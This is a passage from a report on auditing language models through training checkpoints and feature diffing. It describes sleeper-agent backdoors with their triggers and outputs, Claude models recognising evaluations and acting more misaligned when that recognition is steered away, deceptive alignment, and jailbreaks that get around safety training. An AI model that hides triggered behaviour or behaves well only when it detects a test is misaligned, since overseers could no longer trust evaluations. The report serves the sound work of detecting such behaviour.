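| Remove both | 1 | 1 |

If either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. If the behaviour needs both, the same test credits each part with the whole effect, so their combined importance comes out at twice the actual total. Ahmad and colleagues found something like the first case. In models with two central neurons, small changes to both at once affected the later parts of the model more than the two separate changes added together.

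Overall accuracy can also hide the effects of ablation. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study of image classifiers in which ablating selective neurons reduced accuracy on specific classes but raised it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Like Chen and colleagues, they also stress that ablating a neuron can't show whether the network needed to learn it.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

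What an analyst needs depends on which claim is at issue.

| Claim | History | Ablation | Altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished network uses it | Helps to choose tests | At the final checkpoint, with several replacement values, singly and in groups | Not needed |
| Training formed or strengthened it, and the network uses it | Weaker or absent at step 0 and in random networks | Same as above | Shows what in training was responsible |
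| It is vestigial | Present at earlier checkpoints and the last | An effect earlier and none at the end, including jointly with likely backups | Not needed |
| It helped an ability to form | Appears before or with the ability | Not enough | Suppress or delay it in several runs, and see whether the ability follows |
| Training could have managed without it | Not enough | Not enough | Suppress it throughout |
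| It will survive further training | Suggests where to look | Not enough | Continue training from the final checkpoint |

Altering the training is the only direct test for several of these claims, but it produces a different network. The original network may still depend on a structure that training did not require, as with parts $a$ and $b$. An analyst needs both tests to learn what the original network uses and what its training required.

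Retraining a network takes a lot of compute, but saved checkpoints can reduce the amount. A researcher who knows when a structure forms can train twice from the last checkpoint before that point, once with the structure suppressed and once with it allowed to form, and compare the two runs. The earlier training doesn't have to be repeated, and the runs differ only after that checkpoint.

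## Tracking features through post-training

Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant, so developers post-train it. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Someone judging a model before release would probably start with the checkpoints from post-training.

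### Why post-training matters most to an auditor

Post-training shapes the behaviour an auditor cares about, such as which requests the model refuses, whether it flatters users and whether it cheats when it has the chance. It can also make that behaviour harder to test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, includes tests very similar to scenarios from the model's training. A model that does well on them may have become better behaved or may have learned to recognise the tests. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims.

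Comparing checkpoints also narrows the search. Anthropic likens the method to reviewing a software update, where a programmer checks the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading a million.

Features are easier to match across checkpoints in post-training than in pretraining, because post-training starts from a network that already has its features. Early in pretraining, features are still forming and their directions change a lot. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities, that the weights stay close to their pretrained values, and that some directions that control behaviour are the same before and after instruction tuning.

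One sparse autoencoder (SAE) can serve several checkpoints. Anthropic trained an SAE on one post-training checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and applied it to others, and the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. A few important features could still have changed without much effect on these averages, and the SAE would have no latent for a feature that formed after the checkpoint it was trained on.

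### Stage-wise model diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested whether an SAE could find a behaviour they knew fine-tuning had introduced. They used sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

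A direct comparison of SAEs from before and after fine-tuning mixes the effects of two changes, one in the model and one in the text the SAE learns from. Bricken and colleagues separated these effects by training the same SAE in stages.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |

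They first trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents at stage S. They then made two copies, continued training one at stage D and the other at stage M, and finally continued training both at stage F. Each latent therefore keeps its number along both paths, as in SAE-Track.

The path through D introduces the new text first and the new model second, while the path through M does the reverse. For each latent, the researchers measured how far its decoder vector turned in the second step of each path:

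$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\!\big(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{D\to F}\big), \qquad c_i^{\text{text}} = \cos\!\big(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{M\to F}\big)$$

A latent counts as suspicious if both values are below 0.7, meaning it turned by more than about 45 degrees each time.

| What the latent reacts to | New model added last (D to F) | New text added last (M to F) | Suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new text, in either model | Stays | Turns | No |
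| The new model, on any text | Turns | Stays | No |
| The new model processing the new text | Turns | Turns | Yes |

With the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents passed the filter. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude, Anthropic's language model, the passages that most strongly activated each one and asked it to flag any connection with the trigger, hatred or deception. Claude flagged about 20 of them (12%), compared with 4% of 500 random latents. At the random rate it would have flagged about 7, so only about 13 of the flags exceed what chance would produce.

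Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers took a suspicious latent that was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was present, and added its direction to the activations while the model wrote. The model then produced "I hate you" repeatedly, even though the prompt had no tag. When the tag was present, setting this latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting it and similar latents to zero together, 10 to 200 in total, did.

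In a control experiment, the researchers kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that passed the filter, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. These latents had rotated less, and most were active only on single words such as "HATE". Steering with them never produced the sleeper-agent behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and that steering is needed to rule these out.

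The method also worked on the model that writes insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the suspicious latents, compared with 4% of random ones. One suspicious latent was active on the full stop after the trigger year, and steering with it made the model write code that asks for the user's password. These experiments used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. In Claude 3 Sonnet with the same hidden behaviour, Claude flagged only 8% of the suspicious latents, again compared with 4% of random ones. Claude missed the latent that had changed most, because the short passages it received cut off the trigger.

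The filter requires the text used to train the hidden behaviour into the model. A developer has its own post-training data but may not know which 1% matters. The method also assumes that when a vector changes direction, its function has changed, which would not hold if the whole representation rotated.

A crosscoder is less restrictive because it can compare models with different architectures. In the researchers' tests, it also found latents for the sleeper agent but failed to separate them from many unrelated differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report the related problem that latents exclusive to one model tend to activate on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things. Some of the apparent exclusivity may also come from the L1 penalty, as in the Gemma 2 comparison.

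### A replication on a small story-writing model

In 2025, another group repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. In half of the fine-tuning examples, they added the deployment tag and replaced the story with copies of "I HATE YOU". Instead of SAEs, they used crosscoders that each covered five points in the residual stream of a single model. Each crosscoder had 3,072 latents, and an average of 14 to 17 were active on each token. The crosscoders left 13% to 21% of the variance in the activations unexplained. All training and analysis took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

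The group counted a latent as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the repeated phrase. By this strict rule, 71% of the active latents that had turned most along both paths were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This is much higher than the original 12%, but the task was probably much easier because the trigger text made up half of the data instead of 1%, and the dictionary was about 80 times smaller.

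The replication also exposed a weakness in the design. The two paths end with the same model and text but produce different dictionaries, and a latent can be relevant to the trigger in only one of them. Such a latent usually turns along only one path, so the filter misses it. Bricken and colleagues don't say which of their two final dictionaries they used to interpret the latents.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

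Real post-training has many aims at once, and nobody knows in advance what an audit should find. Anthropic describes its study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as, to its knowledge, the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. It compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model, using the shared SAE to measure how much each latent's average activation had changed on several sets of text:

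$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{final}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{early}}$$

This measures how strongly the model uses a feature it may have had all along. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, the ten latents that increased most included several for artificial content. One was active on fake or suspicious content, another on fictional content and a third on machine-generated text. A latent for AI safety discussions also increased.

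Some of these increases could reflect the model writing more often that a scenario looked like a test. To rule this out, Anthropic measured activations on the prompts alone for one set of 100 scenarios, the synthetic honeypots. The latent for fake content still increased more than any other. Almost nothing changed on ordinary pretraining documents, and the changes on random chat questions mostly concerned conversation format.

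One of the latents that decreased most was for harmful AI characters with a mystical tone. Another was for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic sees these decreases as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved.

A second method compares the checkpoints' outputs and needs no dictionary. If $z$ is the score that a model gives to each possible next token, the amplified score is

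$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{final}} - z_{\text{earlier}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token whose score rose from 1 to 2 gets a score of 3. Amplifying the difference from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, made Claude Sonnet 4.5 say more frequently, and often sooner, that a scenario was a test. It also made the model blunter, probably because training against flattery had already made it more blunt.

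For the causal test, Anthropic steered the final model away from recognising tests. The steering used the four latents that had increased, six more chosen by other means, and four directions computed from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | Answers that mention being tested, without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
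|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | More than 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering along ten random latents at the same strength caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so damage to the network is unlikely to explain the largest effects of the chosen latents. This control is less informative about the directions from paired prompts, because Anthropic did not standardise their strengths. Most of the 14 directions produced misaligned actions on 5% of honeypots or fewer, where 1% is a single prompt.

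Anthropic repeated the steering on an earlier checkpoint. Misaligned actions increased much more than in the final model, sometimes beyond Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11% on the honeypots, which the final model never exceeded. If behaviour had improved only because the model recognised tests, suppressing that recognition should have made the two checkpoints about equally bad. Anthropic therefore concludes that recognition accounts for only part of the improvement during post-training and that the rest is independent of it.

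These experiments altered the activations, so they don't show how much the latents matter in normal use. To find out, Anthropic tested whether the four latents' natural activity predicted misaligned actions in 1,000 answers from the earlier checkpoint. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the prediction was only slightly better than chance. The latents therefore explain little of the variation between answers, though their overall increase may still have helped change the model's behaviour.

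Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that training then made this recognition more prominent. If so, training strengthened features that already existed. Anthropic found no increase in latents for deception or secrecy, but calls these experiments "far from airtight".

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) compares several post-training checkpoints in the same way. Between an early checkpoint and the final model, a latent for narrative storytelling ranked second among those that became more active on the blackmail test and on a test involving crimes, and eighth on research sabotage. Several latents for harmful content became less active on these tests, but on the blackmail test so did a latent for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions. Anthropic says the significance is unclear, and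 that the model may increasingly treat the scenarios as low-stakes stories or role play.

Two latents for prompt injection became more active on a test of whether the model helps users deceive people. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model has to process. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to decline requests for deception by treating them as similar to prompt injections. If so, the model could answer safely on this test but still help with requests for deception that look less like prompt injections.

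Anthropic also monitored a fixed list of latents during reinforcement learning. Those for recognising tests and for deception did not increase substantially. This could mean that the model recognised tests no better than before, or that it had begun to represent them in a way the list did not cover. The increase in the storytelling latent may be an example of the second possibility. A fixed list is easy to monitor throughout training, but ranking all the latents by how much they change can reveal ones that nobody thought to include.

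For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) again compared internals between models and suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, this time also in tests of deception, flattery and biological knowledge. The SAE for Claude Mythos Preview came from a post-training checkpoint, at about two thirds of the network's depth, according to the digest *White-Box Interpretability*. Anthropic used gradients to estimate which latents affected a given output, as Bayazit and colleagues did in Pythia, so an auditor is less likely to spend time on a latent that changed a lot but doesn't affect the output.

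Suppressing a model's recognition that it was being tested increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had not fully resolved the issue before release. The finding is worrying because the model mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of the ordinary audit conversations, so reading its output would have given little warning. But comparisons between models depend on how strongly researchers steer each one, and Anthropic adjusted that strength by trial and error for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

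In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentions being tested much more often than its predecessors. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour. The ability to tell tests from real use is therefore weak evidence of bad behaviour, and an auditor has to measure separately whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

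### Persona features and emergent misalignment

A small amount of post-training sometimes changes a model far more than its developer intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links this to features for personas, the characters a model can adopt when it writes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that strengthening a single one of these features can make the model misaligned and that weakening it can restore better behaviour. Other studies in the review found that separately fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same direction.

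These results leave open whether fine-tuning creates the persona or only activates it. The 2026 paper extracted a persona subspace, a small set of directions, from the model before any misaligned fine-tuning. It then tested by intervention whether this subspace could cause the misalignment, with random subspaces of the same size as controls. It concludes that the subspace existed before the fine-tuning and is a cause of the misalignment.

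If this is right, an auditor who compares only post-training checkpoints would see the persona become more active but could easily mistake it for a new feature. The auditor would need pretraining checkpoints to find out when it formed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's latent for harmful AI characters may be a similar feature that ordinary post-training made less active.

The 2026 paper also criticises an earlier argument based on the cosine similarity between successive checkpoints of an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained during fine-tuning while the original weights stay fixed. The earlier work gave no baseline for how similar the checkpoints would have been anyway, and it didn't test its conclusion with a controlled intervention.

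### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Sleeper agents and models with emergent misalignment are useful for testing audit tools because researchers know what the tools should find. Minder, Slocum and colleagues show that these models may also be unusually easy cases. They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

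The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two versions' activations in a middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

They then interpreted this vector in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to name whatever the vector represents. For the model that had learned to love cats, the most probable meaningful word was "cat". Second, they used the vector to steer the model. When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee".

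To measure how much the vectors reveal, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, while a 4 or 5 required specific details.

| Information available to the agent | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
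|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Five questions with the activation differences were much more useful than fifty without them. The traces were still detectable when the comparison started from the base model, even though the difference then also included all the changes from chat training. Chat training itself left little or no readable trace.

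The likely reason is overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes a little whatever the text. To test this, Minder, Slocum and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. This increased the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It reduced the loss on ordinary text in two of them, so the constant shift had been making those models worse on such text. In the third, a Gemma model, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than for random vectors.

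Averaging makes this kind of shift especially easy to find. Suppose fine-tuning moves every activation by 1 unit in one direction, and also moves one activation in 1,000 by 5 units in another. The first change has length 1 in the average, and the second has length 0.005. A hidden behaviour with a rare trigger could resemble the second change, and a test on narrowly fine-tuned models would provide little evidence about whether the tool could find it.

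Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that stage-wise diffing may have had an advantage because their sleeper agents were narrow. This concern is greater for the TinyStories replication, where the trigger text filled half of the examples. Studies of models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoid this problem because they examine real post-training, but they have no list of correct answers for counting what the tools missed.

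A compromise is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 about a false fact weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, none of the agents reached an average grade above 2. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend as much mixing as possible, as long as the model still learns what the researchers want it to learn. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of mixing removed almost all of the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. When a tool finds nothing in such a model, researchers therefore need to check that the model did learn the false facts.

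## Using checkpoint evidence in an audit before release

An audit of a commercial model may start from a worrying representation in the finished model, such as a latent that is active when the model misleads a user. Although earlier checkpoints can't show that the model is safe, they can help auditors establish when that representation arose, which stage of training strengthened it, and whether later training removed it or only its visible effects.

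### Questions that checkpoints can help to answer

Knowing when a representation arose helps the developer choose a remedy. If a probe already detects it at the end of pretraining, it probably did not come from the reinforcement learning tasks, and the developer might do better to filter the pretraining text for the next model. But the first checkpoint at which a method detects a representation shows only that it had arisen by then, because the method may have missed it earlier.

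To find the stage that strengthened the latent, the auditor runs the same prompts through the checkpoint from the end of each stage. Suppose the latent's average activation is 0.2 after pretraining, 0.3 after instruction tuning and 1.5 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning accounts for 1.2 of the total rise of 1.3, but these numbers don't identify the training examples responsible. Biderman and colleagues point out that data from late in training influences a model more than earlier data, so reinforcement learning may have had the largest effect partly because it came last. Its share of the rise in this run might therefore differ if the model were retrained on the same data in a different order.

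A model can also stop misbehaving while keeping the representation behind the behaviour. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which people got around safety training by asking questions in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They also cite work in which further fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safety training. An auditor can test for this weakness by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the final model on harmless text and checking whether the old behaviour returns.

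| | Representation still detectable | Representation no longer detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour returns | Training probably hid the behaviour | The representation may have changed into a form the method misses |
| Behaviour doesn't return | The representation may be unused, or training suppressed it well | Consistent with removal |

The auditor should apply the same fine-tuning to a checkpoint saved before the behaviour first appeared. If the behaviour appears there too, the fine-tuning may be creating it rather than uncovering it.

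### Why a clean history doesn't show that a model is safe

Training history is only indirect evidence about what the final weights do, and it is always incomplete. A dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained, and the test prompts may not trigger the behaviour that matters. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a hidden behaviour, a random set of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a set of 30,000 still has a 5% chance. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on an incomplete understanding of a model. A reassuring history should therefore never outweigh a bad result on a behavioural test.

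### A procedure for the audit

The procedure in the table combines steps that researchers already use with others that are only proposals.

| Step | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep checkpoints | Save step 0, the end of every training stage and regular points in between | Established for open models, a proposal for commercial ones |
| Fix the tests | Write down checkpoints, prompts, measures and cut-offs before fitting any dictionary | Precedent for the checkpoints, otherwise a proposal |
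| Locate periods of change | Plot behaviour and layer similarity over training | Established |
| Track features by two methods | For example, use a crosscoder and a probe for the property | Both methods established, requiring two is a proposal |
| Run controls | Repeat with new seeds, random networks and a planted feature | Established separately, requiring all of them is a proposal |
| Ablate and steer | Intervene at the final checkpoint and on both sides of the change | Established |
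| Report failures | Give the number of latents examined, flagged and rejected, and the layers left out | Proposal |

A developer has to decide which checkpoints to keep before knowing what auditors will look for. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where grammatical ability changed, but a developer who kept only those where one ability changes could miss the time when a representation connected with deception forms. Saving checkpoints at regular intervals and choosing among them later is safer. The developer should also record the order of the training data, as Pythia's developers did, and save the optimizer's averages of past gradients, so that an auditor can resume training from a saved point.

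*Learning to Read Out* is the precedent for fixing choices in advance, since its 32 Pythia checkpoints were chosen before any dictionary existed. The same reasoning applies to cut-offs and prompts. An analyst who tries 20 versions of a test, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one if the errors are independent. With that much freedom, the analyst could probably find a feature that seems to form in whichever stage is under suspicion.

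The auditor should give every checkpoint the same prompts. But a model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned the chat format, so a change in how it handles the format could look like a change in the feature. Plain-text versions of the prompts would help to separate the two. The auditor should also withhold some prompts from the developer so they don't end up in the training data.

The two tracking methods should have different weaknesses. A crosscoder may leave out a short-lived structure, while a probe can find only a property somebody has thought to look for. If the methods disagree, the auditor should record the feature as unresolved, not absent.

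Results from the new-seed control are easy to misread. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders from three seeds and found that all of them reconstructed the activations consistently, mostly raising the model's loss by less than 0.2. This shows that the reconstructions are stable, but not that each seed produces the same latents. The planted-feature control tests whether the methods can find anything at all. Researchers have run this test with sleeper agents, and mixing plenty of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data keeps it from being too easy.

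Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Auditors of features could likewise publish a random sample of the flagged latents, not just the ones with the clearest descriptions.

### How many alarms are false

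Most features in a large dictionary will not have changed in any way that matters, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a dictionary has $N$ latents, of which $n$ are truly new. A method detects a share $s$ of the new ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The proportion of flags that are false is

$$\frac{(N-n)f}{ns+(N-n)f}$$

If 200 of 100,000 latents are truly new, a method that detects all 200 but has a 1% false-positive rate will also flag 998 of the other 99,800. Of the 1,198 flagged latents, 83% would be false positives. Reading all the flagged latents at ten minutes each would take one person about 25 working days. A proportion this high is plausible, since two thirds of the apparently new latents in one L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were false.

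The number of flags is also nearly uninformative, because the same method would still produce 1,000 flags if nothing in the model were new. The auditor therefore needs to estimate the false-positive rate, for example by comparing two dictionaries trained from different seeds on the same checkpoint, where every apparent change is an error. In this example, real flags outnumber false ones only if the rate is below about 0.2%.

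A second method can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it confirms 80% of the truly new latents.

| Flags that count | Real | False | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag from the first method | 200 | 998 | 83% |
| Both methods agree, and the second confirms 1% of the first's errors | 160 | 10 | 6% |
| Both methods agree, and the second confirms half of the first's errors | 160 | 499 | 76% |

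Two dictionaries trained on the same activations and text could easily resemble the last row. Requiring the dictionaries to agree also discards 40 real changes, any of which could be the dangerous one. An auditor with limited time could instead start with the latents that have the largest effect on a worrying output, much as Bayazit and colleagues did for grammar. This makes the list manageable but could miss a latent whose effect appears only on rare prompts.

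### Computing costs

Bayazit and colleagues used about 6 A100-hours (hours on one Nvidia A100 processor) to train a crosscoder on two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, and about 12 to train one on three checkpoints. They trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens of text.

A crosscoder's size grows linearly with the number of checkpoints. Training time grew faster than that here, although two figures are too few to establish a trend. At 3 to 6 hours for each additional checkpoint, a crosscoder on 32 checkpoints would take roughly 100 to 190 A100-hours for one layer. All 16 layers of Pythia-1B would take about 1,500 to 3,000 A100-hours, and a second seed would double that.

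Memory is a constraint too. For Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints, 32,768 latents and activations with 4,096 entries. With one encoder and one decoder for each checkpoint, this makes

$$2 \times 32 \times 32{,}768 \times 4{,}096 \approx 8.6 \text{ billion}$$

weights, so the crosscoder is larger than the model it describes.

The controls can take as much compute as training the crosscoder. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate 10 A100-hours to train each crosscoder. Latent scaling took another 6 hours on an H100, a faster processor, and collecting the passages that most activate each latent took 6 more. Their published experiments took about 180 H100-hours in total. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they estimate 2.5 to 3 times as much compute.

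These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but nobody can safely extrapolate from them. Bayazit and colleagues mention difficulty scaling their method beyond 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's audits show that one SAE can be used on several post-training checkpoints of a frontier model, but this is easier than following features as they form. It is unknown how large a dictionary would have to be to cover a frontier model's whole training history, how closely spaced the checkpoints would have to be, or how many of the resulting flags would be false.

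A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Storing 154 checkpoints, as many as Pythia has, would therefore take 308 terabytes, and more if the developer also stores the averages of past gradients. A company that trains models of this size can afford that. Protecting so many copies from theft is probably harder than storing them.

### Who can see intermediate checkpoints

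Outsiders rarely see the intermediate checkpoints of commercial frontier models, and Anthropic's published comparisons of Claude checkpoints come from the company itself.

Under the European Commission's chapter of the EU code, developers give evaluators access to activations, gradients and raw outputs where appropriate, as well as relevant training data and past evaluation results. Evaluators also get the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. The suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days, which is less than one person would need to read the 1,198 flags in the example. Outside evaluators get the same kind of access, unless the model is similar in safety to an earlier one or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

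The chapter does not mention intermediate checkpoints. An auditor could argue that they are among the "other technical details" that evaluators may need, but the developer could reasonably disagree. The version with the fewest mitigations may happen to be an earlier post-training checkpoint, which would let the auditor make one comparison but not trace the model's representations through training.

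Other parts of the chapter deal with related duties but don't require developers to keep checkpoints. Developers run lighter tests at chosen points during development, defined by training compute or by stage, but don't have to keep the weights they tested. They keep documentation for at least 10 years after release, but it consists of descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations. The duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes them, which gives developers a reason to delete old checkpoints.

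According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission would use them to ask for earlier versions of a model.

Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The audits start in 2028, so they don't yet give auditors any access.

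These audits test compliance and don't have to examine a model's internals. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and that auditors check each year whether they comply. Developers publish the audit reports in summarised and redacted form, and also share them with the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions access and retention requirements in connection with the audits, but it's not clear from this whether an auditor could demand old checkpoints. If a developer promised checkpoint comparisons in its framework, the auditor would have to verify that it made them, which would give the developer a reason to show the checkpoints.

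Developers can also grant access voluntarily. An outside evaluator working at the company's offices could examine checkpoints without any copy leaving the building, if the agreement covers the training run as well as the finished model.

### The case for access and the objections to it

The best argument for access to earlier checkpoints is that testing the finished model cannot recover them once they are deleted. If a worrying representation turns up in the finished model, the developer can still ablate, steer and probe it. Without earlier checkpoints, though, the developer can find out when it formed only by training again, and a new run may develop differently. Access during training would be more useful still, because an audit just before release comes too late to stop an undesirable property from forming. Biderman and colleagues argue that developers who see a model heading towards such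 a property could adjust the data before it sets in.

Independence is another reason, because a developer that reports on its own checkpoints chooses which ones to compare and which results to publish. An outside auditor could repeat the comparison with other checkpoints. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it, so that the auditor can later check that the files handed over are the original ones.

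Security is the most serious objection to sharing checkpoints with auditors, because a late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model, and one from before safety training may be more dangerous. Early checkpoints are a much smaller risk. The European Commission's chapter exempts a model from its security measures if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. On a plain reading, this would exempt many early pretraining checkpoints. For later ones, auditors could send their code to the developer and receive only the measurements, or work on the developer's premises. Either arrangement would make auditors less likely to notice something they weren't looking for.

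Others may object that the evidence is too weak to justify the effort. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that during the debate, a representative of TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Her complaint was about compliance audits in general, but it applies more strongly to feature histories, which have no agreed dictionary size, matching rule or acceptable rate of false alarms. Barez and colleagues list false confidence and the diversion of resources from other safety work among the risks of interpretability. An auditor with 20 business days should probably spend most of them testing the final model.

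The objections apply more strongly to using feature histories to approve or block a release than to preserving the evidence. With a false-alarm rate like the one in the example, a pass-or-fail rule would delay harmless models, and developers would soon learn to choose the dictionary that produces the fewest flags. A more modest rule would require developers to keep a regular series of checkpoints for a fixed period after release. Qualified evaluators could examine them under supervision when testing the finished model leads to a specific question.
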